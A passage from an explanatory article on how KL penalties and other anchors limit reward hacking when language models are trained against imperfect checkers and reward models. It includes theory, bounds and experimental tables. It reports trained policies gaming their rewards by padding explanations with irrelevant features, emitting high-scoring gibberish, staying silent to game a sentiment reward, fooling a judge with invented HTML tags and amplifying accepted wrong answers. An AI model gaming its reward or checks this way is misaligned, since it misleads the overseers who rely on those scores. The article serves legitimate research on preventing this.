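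The paper also proves that nobody can detect accepted errors from the checker's verdicts alone. Two tasks can have the same prompts, checker and starting policy, even if every accepted answer is correct in one task and half the accepted answers are wrong in the other. Correctness never enters the training calculation, so both runs produce the same kind of record. A penalty on how far the policy moves cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers, because it adds no information about which answers are correct.

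Audits supply that information by showing whether an accepted answer is really correct. In the experiment, the training program adjusted each update to make the audited errors less likely, but removed any part of the adjustment that would have changed how fast the overall acceptance rate rose. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any probability that the accepted errors lost went to correct answers. The model reached 97.2% correct when the researchers audited all the accepted answers, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

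Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers is still a lot of work. R1-Zero's training used 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. If its checkers had accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those accepted would have meant judging about 670,000 answers. By comparison, the InstructGPT team had human rankings for 33,000 prompts. The experiment's audits were also always right, and the paper warns that mistaken audits would weaken the correction.

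### Seven spoiled checkers

Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task in which a program could calculate the true reward for every answer. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case had ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. There were only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program could work out exactly which features had determined each decision. The true reward combined precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the model cited.

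The researchers introduced faults into the checker in seven ways and trained the model for 150 steps with each version. They then measured the true reward on rules the model had not seen in training. The true reward was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores for the same checker, they come from separate runs.

| Checker | True reward after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
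| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | Exploited |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 | Exploited |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 | Almost nothing to learn from |
| Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.821 | Slight loss |
| The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Large loss, no exploitation |
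| The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 | Large loss, no exploitation |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 | No measurable harm |

The model exploited two of the checkers by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. With a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, it would get about 0.55 under the exact reward, but neither of the two checkers penalized the five extra features. Compared with training on the exact reward, training on the checker that tested only whether the features were sufficient lowered the true reward by 0.218 on average, and training on recall alone lowered it by 0.179.

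The checker that looked only at the decision failed differently. Nearly every explanation named the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, which left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

The random errors did more damage here than Plesner and colleagues' results suggest. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each one, the checker misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations. But the model did not exploit these errors. In three of the four noisy runs it cited fewer features as training went on, and in all four the noisy checker scored its explanations below their true value. Random errors can therefore ruin training if they affect most answers, even though the model cannot learn to trigger them.

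The language model used as a judge did well because it mostly ranked explanations correctly. Other models have been worse judges, including the small predictor in Plesner and colleagues' experiment. When Dash and colleagues had a model judge its own answers during training, its judgments became more lenient, and the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. A rule-based checker at least doesn't change when the policy's weights do.

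The size of the loss in Arunkumar's experiment is uncertain. The researchers repeated the test of the more heavily exploited checker in ten runs with different software and hardware. The true reward was lower than with the exact checker every time, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it.

They had more success predicting which checkers would cause trouble. Before training, they wrote pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often each checker gave the worse one a higher score, with ties counting as half an error. The checker that tested only whether the features were enough had a 21% error rate, and the one that checked only the decision did no better than chance. At the same rate of ranking errors, checkers that scored explanations too generously did more damage than those that scored too harshly.

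This test requires knowing the true quality of at least some answers. A program could calculate that quality for the access rules, but for ordinary software, people would have to judge which of two programs is better, and test suites are used largely to avoid that work.

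## What a KL anchor can guarantee in theory

Reward models overrate some replies, and checkers accept some wrong answers. The KL anchor is often the only part of the training objective that discourages exploiting either kind of error. We can calculate its effect exactly because the anchored objective has a simple solution.

### The best policy under the anchor

For a single prompt, RLHF maximizes the average, over replies y that the policy π generates, of

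r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))

where r is the reward, ρ the reference policy and β the price of departure. To find the best policy, take the reference policy's probability for each reply, multiply it by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the sum of all these products, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

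β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

For any two replies a and b, the formula gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = ρ(a)/ρ(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Only the difference between the scores matters, and β determines how much. A one-point lead multiplies a reply's odds by about 7.4 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. In the earlier example of a reference policy that flatters 10% of the time, the best policy flatters 45% of the time when β is 0.5 and 99.96% of the time when β is 0.1.

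The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, with a KL anchor, a reply with zero probability under the reference policy will always have zero probability under the trained policy. This protects less than it seems to, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability.

### The anchor as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence about what people want, and the best policy is the posterior. Suppose a model tells two jokes equally often, one with a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the other with a 30% chance. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1, the best policy tells the first joke 75% of the time and the second 25%. These are the probabilities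 that the original model told each joke, given that the joke it told was inoffensive.

On this reading, the anchor is needed even when the reward is perfect, because without it the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody would want this from a language model, even if that reply really were the best one. They also separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it, such as reinforcement learning or discarding unacceptable replies and sampling again. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) took the idea further by using feedback during pretraining, which tended to work better than adding it only later.

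However, the quality of Bayesian inference depends on its evidence, which here comes from the reward model. If a reward model overrates flattery, a policy that performs the inference perfectly will still flatter too much. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that policies can exploit reward models and that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β.

### When the mix of good and bad replies stays the same

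Suppose the reference policy gives a correct reply 40% of the time, a flawed one 10% of the time and an obviously bad one 50% of the time. A checker gives the correct and flawed replies a reward of 1 and the bad one a reward of 0. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the first two probabilities by exp(2), or 7.39, which gives 2.96 and 0.74, and leaves the third at 0.5. Dividing all three by their sum, 4.20, gives the probabilities in the second column of numbers below. The last two columns show what happens if a reward model scores the flawed reply 1.5 instead.

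| | Reference policy | Both score 1, β = 0.5 | Flawed scores 1.5, β = 0.5 | Flawed scores 1.5, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reply | 40% | 70% | 54% | 3% |
| Flawed reply | 10% | 18% | 37% | 97% |
| Bad reply | 50% | 12% | 9% | Almost 0% |
| Flawed share of the first two | 20% | 20% | 40% | 97% |

When the two accepted replies have equal rewards, training makes both more common, but one in five accepted replies is flawed before and after, whatever the value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* describes this kind of training as a filter. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 fits this description. A reward model usually gives different replies different scores, so even a small error in favor of the flawed reply increases its share of accepted replies, and lowering β makes the increase larger.

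The mix of flawed and sound answers among those accepted stays the same only within each prompt. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of the reference policy's answers to an easy question, and 10% of those accepted answers are flawed. It accepts 10% of the answers to a hard question, and 50% of those are flawed. If the two questions come up equally often, 14% of all accepted answers are flawed. After strong optimization, the checker accepts nearly every answer to both questions, and the overall flawed share rises to 30%, although the share for each question has not changed. In the experimental setting of *Wrong the Same Way*, this effect alone would raise the overall share by about six percentage points.

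These results describe the policy that maximizes the objective. Actual training adjusts weights that all prompts share, and it often stops well before reaching this policy or uses a very small penalty, so the mix can change even when rewards are equal.

### How common a rare exploit can become

A limit on the KL divergence also limits how often the policy can exploit its reward. Sort all replies into exploits and everything else. If the reference policy exploits with probability p and the trained policy with probability q, then

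KL(π, ρ) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This follows from the data processing inequality, which implies that grouping outcomes cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same bound to calculate how far a model must move to solve a problem it rarely solves. The table shows the highest exploitation rate that each limit allows.

| KL limit (nats) | Reference policy exploits once in 1,000 replies | Reference policy exploits once in a million |
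|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 39% | 18% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% |
| 6.91 | 100% | 55% |
| 13.82 | 100% | 100% |

If the reference policy uses an exploit with probability p, a trained policy can use it every time once the KL limit reaches log(1/p). For an exploit the reference policy uses once in 1,000 replies, that is 6.91 nats. The 8-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used would let a policy always do anything the reference policy did at least once in 3,000 attempts. Several experiments on overoptimization went beyond 200 nats, where the limit excludes almost nothing.

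Developers set the penalty coefficient β more often than they set a limit on the KL divergence, but β implies a limit. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that does at least as well on the full objective, reward minus penalty, can have a divergence no larger than its gain in average reward over the reference policy, divided by β. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives this bound for an idealized form of training. With rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.5 allows at most 2 nats. The β of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* would allow 1,000 nats, even if the engineers had never replaced the reference policy.

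*Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the bound keeps exploitation rare only if the reference policy rarely exploits the reward and the divergence is small. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the anchor a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault.

### Small shifts in a long reply

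Training programs usually apply the KL penalty token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A change that looks negligible at one token can become large over a long reply. Shifting the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 57% and 43% adds only about 0.01 nats of KL divergence. After 700 such shifts the total is 6.9 nats, enough in principle to turn a behavior with a 1-in-1,000 chance into a certainty.

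The policy can also use most of its divergence on a few tokens. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral was both the student and the reference policy. Another network rewarded the teacher according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers designed the policy so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

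With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. Most of the divergence came from starting the silence. After that, the original Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so the penalty for continuing it was small. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. In comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 judged the original Mixtral better than the 10-nat policies 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policies 89% of the time.

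Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep silent like this. If they were right, the policy was more than 10 nats from human behavior while staying within 10 nats of a model trained to imitate people. An imitator must assign some probability to things people would never do, because its training data is too limited to rule them out, and reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. Cohen and colleagues proved that an idealized imitator has this problem in new situations, especially with simple behaviors, and that the problem shrinks extremely slowly as training data grows. They proposed anchoring to an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models.

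### Light and heavy tails

The calculations so far have used fixed scores for a few replies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when the reward is the true utility plus an error that can be arbitrarily large. The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Wealth and stock-market returns are common examples, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

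With light tails, weakening the penalty can keep raising true utility, as in the earlier example of normally distributed noise. If utility and error in that example are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the best policy gains 1/β points of each. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that utility grows without limit as β approaches zero if utility and error are independent and light-tailed and utility has no upper bound.

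With heavy tails, the policy can gain reward with much less KL divergence. It behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, but slightly more often gives a reply with an enormous error in its reward. Suppose the policy's total probability of giving a reply that scores above some threshold t is 10/t. These replies alone add at least ten points to the average reward, however high t is. The table compares the KL divergence when the reference policy's chance of exceeding t is 1/t², a heavy tail, with the divergence when it is exp(−t), a light one.

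| Threshold t | Share of replies above it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can raise its average reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. If utility has light tails, a policy this close to the reference policy cannot have much higher average utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for the best policy also breaks down, because Z is infinite however large β is. Training might not find a policy that gains reward this way, but no choice of β rules one out.

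To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, the researchers tested two public models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was extremely unlikely and scored about 2.6 points above the chatbot's average. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by 0.026 points at a KL divergence of 13 nats.

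This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would also prevent catastrophic Goodhart. A checker that returns 0 or 1 does this automatically, though it can still accept wrong answers. For some tasks a limit would create a new error. For example, a stock-trading program with limited rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

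Kwa and colleagues think that the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the errors were not independent of utility, as in the earlier example of a reward model that favors long answers. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can make stricter selection stop improving quality. If a reward model scores very good and very bad replies accurately but makes large random errors on ordinary ones, the highest scores will mostly go to ordinary replies that it overrated. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the KL anchor alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

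### Harsher penalties for rare replies

One response is to replace the KL divergence with a measure that rises faster when a rare reply becomes common. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π, ρ) = Σ ρ(y) (π(y)/ρ(y) − 1)²

A chi-squared limit of 0.5 lets the rate of a one-in-1,000 exploit rise to about 2.3%, and that of a one-in-a-million exploit to about 0.07%. A KL limit of 0.5 nats lets them rise to 13% and 5%. Because the two limits are on different scales, it is more useful to compare the two rates under each limit. Making the exploit 1,000 times rarer cuts its permitted rate by a factor of about 33 under chi-squared, but less than three under KL.

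*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that a common training method, in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts, maximizes an estimate of the improvement while keeping the same chi-squared measure within a limit set by the data. Done exactly, this training cannot lower the success rate, and it barely changes the policy when all the options succeed about equally often. But the guarantee applies to whatever counts as success, which may differ from the true objective.

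The Rényi divergences are a family that includes the KL divergence as a limiting case, and the order-2 divergence equals log(1 + χ²). In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. At order 2, the best policy weights each reply by how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas with KL the weight grows exponentially with the score. In their experiments, Rényi penalties kept the reward closer to a stronger reward model's judgment than a KL penalty did. But they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially, because common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

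### Penalizing where an agent ends up

In a long task, small changes in an agent's actions can lead it into very different situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin, with a proxy reward that puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The program can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, which keeps its action probabilities close to that policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

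Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action. They assumed that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation c over the situations and actions the reference policy produces, and proved that

true gain ≥ (1/c) × (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, and χ² measures the change in visits. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. They also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee in general.

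The experiments tested the idea in three simulations and on a chatbot, using a gold reward model for the chatbot. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
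| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. In the glucose task, the penalty on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, while the penalty on visits recovered most of the possible gain. These results somewhat overstate how well both methods would work in practice, because the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which developers would not normally have. The penalty on visits also requires training an extra network alongside the policy to estimate how often it visits each situation.

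For a chatbot that writes a single reply, penalizing visits is the same as penalizing actions, because the prompt is the only situation and the whole reply is the only action. The small advantage in the last column therefore comes from using chi-squared instead of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ once developers trained language models over long conversations or with tools, where a model's earlier actions affect the situations it faces next.

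## Experiments that varied or removed the KL anchor

The theory describes a policy that training rarely reaches, so researchers have tested what the anchor does in practice by training otherwise similar policies with a strong KL penalty, a weak one or none. Game developers and language-model developers adopted the penalty for different reasons, which affects what these comparisons can show.

### Exploration in StarCraft

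AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the match, so it needed little protection from a faulty reward. Vinyals and colleagues penalized the agent for moving away from a policy trained on human games so that it would keep exploring a wide range of human strategies. In a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up, they introduced the different uses of human data one at a time. Their rating scale gives 0 points to a program that never acts and 603 to the game's built-in Elite opponent.

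| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with a KL penalty and records of human strategies | 1,540 |

In AlphaStar, reinforcement learning raised the imitation policy's rating by 464 points with the KL penalty and by only 84 without it. The penalty therefore helped the agent earn more of a correct reward, which is a different benefit from preventing exploitation of an incorrect one.

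Human data may also have kept AlphaStar from exploiting its interface. The agent could select any group of units anywhere on the map, which gave it more flexibility than human players have. Vinyals and colleagues reported that it did not seem to take advantage of this, and they attributed its restraint to what it had learned from human data. They did not separate the effect of the KL penalty from the effect of starting with imitation. A much smaller project, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), trained three StarCraft II agents, and the one trained without a KL penalty developed the most unusual strategy. The missing penalty is a plausible reason, but three agents are too few to be sure.

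Other game researchers have used a KL term simply to make programs play like humans. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the term keeps a program's choices close to human ones while the program searches for a move.

### Gibberish with a nearly perfect score

Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to fine-tune a sequence generator with rewards based on music theory. Ziegler's team wanted varied and coherent text, as AlphaStar's designers wanted varied play. The team also wanted to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, a reason that did not apply to AlphaStar.

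One experiment trained a policy without the KL penalty to continue passages from books. The reward came from a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that scored how positive the text sounded. In the published samples, the policy gave the same continuation to every passage, a string of words that began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". Its average score was about +8.0, which means the classifier gave the text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

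The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. The samples varied slightly more but were still gibberish and scored about the same. The KL penalty worked better because it favored text to which a language model assigned high probability, and such text is usually readable.

A KL penalty can keep a policy's text fluent without making it what the researchers want. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only such text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

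Runs with the same penalty coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference policy. For some experiments, the team therefore chose a target divergence and had the training program adjust β, by up to 2% at a time, to reach it. The targets were 10 nats for positive text and 6 nats for descriptive text.

### The same gold reward at the same distance

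It is easy to show that a KL penalty prevents gibberish, but harder to show that it gives a better policy than training for less time. Gao and colleagues tested the second claim by varying the penalty coefficient β while keeping the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each.

A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty. For example, if a run with a penalty settles at a KL divergence of 50 nats, a run without one has about the same gold reward when it reaches 50 nats. Stopping the second run there would give about the same result as using the penalty.

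At the same KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but no higher gold scores. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have thought the penalty had improved the policy.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their runs without a KL penalty were also partly restrained, because their training algorithm, PPO, discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which slows drift from the starting policy. This restraint seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

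### Reasoning models without an anchor

Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, argues that the penalty is unnecessary when a model is learning to write long chains of reasoning, because such a model can move very far from its starting point, whereas RLHF tries to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far. This is a good reason to think that the penalty would slow learning, but it does not show that removing the penalty is harmless.

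Like DeepSeek's engineers, the developers of this system checked answers with a rule instead of a reward model, so a KL anchor had less to protect against. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also describes training with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the KL penalty, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. *APO* (2025) compares the two choices for models that process images as well as text. The model without the penalty learned reasoning tasks faster and scored higher at most training steps, but its training was less stable. The model with the penalty did consistently better on general benchmarks. An anchor may therefore protect skills that the reward does not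 measure, even when the reward is accurate.

### Moving the reference policy

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty in very long training runs because it maintained variety, stabilized learning and reduced overfitting to misleading rewards. But as the policy moved away from its reference, the penalty could dominate the training objective and leave little room for improvement. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the policy, as DeepSeek's engineers did for R1.

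In theory, each reset weakens the anchor. The best policy after one round is proportional to ρ exp(r/β), where ρ is the original reference policy. If that policy becomes the new reference, the best policy after the second round is proportional to

ρ exp(r/β) × exp(r/β) = ρ exp(2r/β)

After k rounds the exponent is kr/β, the same as after a single round with a KL coefficient of β/k. In the earlier example, where the reference policy flatters 10% of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy flatters 45% of the time after one round, 86% after two and 98% after three.

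Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did more than this in practice. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters preferred a policy's summary to the reference summary.

| | Pythia, 1B | Pythia, 2.8B | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference policy | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
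| Reference policy reset | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, the researchers tried a range of β values, and none matched the resets, which suggests that resets did more than weaken the anchor. After the reward leveled off in each round, further training made the policy less sensitive to small changes in its weights. The proxy reward model also became more accurate on the policy's current replies. The researchers therefore suspected that resets worked by leading the policy to places where the reward was less steep.

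### Penalizing steep rewards

Their explanation assumes that similar replies should be about equally good. If a reward model scores two nearly identical replies very differently, at least one score is probably wrong. A sharp peak in the reward is therefore more likely to be an error than a broad plateau is.

Ackermann and colleagues gave a formal version of this argument. Take pairs of replies that are at most a distance δ apart, and suppose that their true rewards differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that the policy produces such a pair with proxy scores more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. The proxy's loss on comparisons then exceeds the loss of a perfect reward model by at least

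2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

If true rewards differ by at most 0.5, and proxy scores differ by more than 2 in a tenth of all pairs, the excess loss is at least 0.013. A policy that produces fewer such pairs lowers this minimum. The full argument assumes continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, but distance between two pieces of text is hard to define. The argument supports testing the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method must work.

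The method, gradient regularization, replaces the KL penalty with a charge for steepness. Training maximizes

average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where the gradient measures how fast the average reward changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the charge. To estimate the effect of this charge, the program calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to make the slope gentler. In one experiment this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

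The researchers compared the methods on general instructions, with a learned reward model, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For GSM8K, the reward came either from a rule that compared the final answer with the known one or from a small language model that was given the correct answer and scored the policy's answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's reply to a reference reply on the instructions, and true accuracy on GSM8K.

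| | Instructions, 3B | Math with rule, 0.5B | Math with rule, 1.5B | Math with judge, 0.5B | Math with judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to exploit the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger policy. With the rule, the same penalty made almost no difference to the larger policy and left the smaller one about eight percentage points worse. Gradient regularization gave the best results in all five columns.

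On instructions, it beat the KL penalty by less than two points for policies with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. It helped most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate of three reward models, resetting the reference policy worked slightly better.

In a harder test on the MATH dataset, a policy with gradient regularization reached 57.6% accuracy, compared with 54.8% without a penalty. The unpenalized policy's accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest rose slightly. The researchers called this reward hacking because the policy concentrated on easy questions. That label seems too strong, since the rule still rewarded correct answers and the decline on hard questions might be a side effect of long training.

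All the policies in these experiments were small. Ackermann and colleagues also warned that a reward could be high and nearly flat across a broad range of wrong answers. Gradient regularization might then steer the policy toward those answers, and the gentle slope would make the reward seem reliable there. They had not seen this happen.

### When training would have removed the exploits

A KL penalty can also preserve exploits that training would otherwise remove. *Wrong the Same Way* shows this on a task small enough that the probability of every possible answer can be calculated.

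The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. It had to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and answer with one of the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. The checker's basic error rate stayed constant at one of the 99 wrong answers per prompt.

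Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the policy on a mixture of correct answers, random answers and a few of the accepted wrong answers. The policy then answered correctly about 44% of the time. Its exploit share, the fraction of accepted answers that were wrong, was about 13% averaged over prompts. The table shows how training without a KL penalty changed this share, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

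| Training method | Each wrong answer accepted on one prompt | One wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, a common optimizer | −10 | +3 |
| Adam with steps three times as large | −10 | +60 |
| GRPO | −10 | +66 |
| Plain gradient descent | −8 | +87 |

Rewarding the same wrong answer on more prompts made exploitation worse with every method that learned successfully. The ten final exploit shares behind the first row's result for the fully shared answer ranged from 2% to 56%. With even larger steps, Adam increased exploitation of wrong answers rewarded on only one prompt, and true accuracy collapsed.

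Prompts affect one another because they share the policy's weights. Let V be the share of all answers that the checker accepts. Training gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one an advantage of −V. Suppose that the policy is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer to every prompt, and that the checker accepts it on a share u of them. The average push on that answer is then

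u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

At the start of training, V was about 0.475. A wrong answer accepted on a quarter of the prompts gets a push of −0.225, which makes it less likely, while one accepted on every prompt gets +0.525, which makes it more likely. As V rises during training, a wrong answer must be accepted on more prompts to keep becoming more likely.

In real training, this simple formula predicted the direction of the other prompts' influence on individual prompts only about as well as chance. The other prompts also do little to discourage a wrong answer if the policy already tends to give it mostly on prompts where it is accepted.

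To test whether the shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network. The number of prompts on which a wrong answer earned reward then made almost no difference. When every prompt had one wrong answer that earned reward, the separate copies reached 95.9% true accuracy, compared with about 84% for the shared network.

The researchers then added a KL penalty in the setting where each wrong answer worked on only one prompt. Without the penalty, training had cut the exploit share by about ten points and reached a true accuracy of 0.978. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 returned the exploit share to its starting value and cut accuracy to 0.821. This matches the theory, in which the best anchored policy keeps the original mix of correct and wrong answers among those the checker accepts. The return of the exploits probably explains about ten of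 the sixteen points of lost accuracy. Most of the rest was probably lost because the penalty kept the model producing some answers that the checker rejected.

Fixing the checker avoids this drawback, but the result depends on which errors are fixed. In another experiment, the checker accepted two wrong answers for each prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to that prompt. One repair removed the shared answer, and another removed the 64 prompt-specific answers. Both eliminated the same number of errors, because the shared answer was an error on every prompt. The policy reached 98.7% accuracy after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. With larger training steps, the gap averaged 38 percentage points. The checker accepted at least 97% of answers in every case, so its acceptance rate did not reveal the lower accuracy.

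The researchers had planted these exploits, which were identical two-digit strings. A language model's exploits are usually more varied, and some, such as editing a test file, could work on many tasks without using the same words. The paper suggests that how widely an exploit spreads across tasks may explain why some studies of imperfect checkers find amplification and others do not, but nobody has measured this in a real language model.

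### Safeguard, brake or cost

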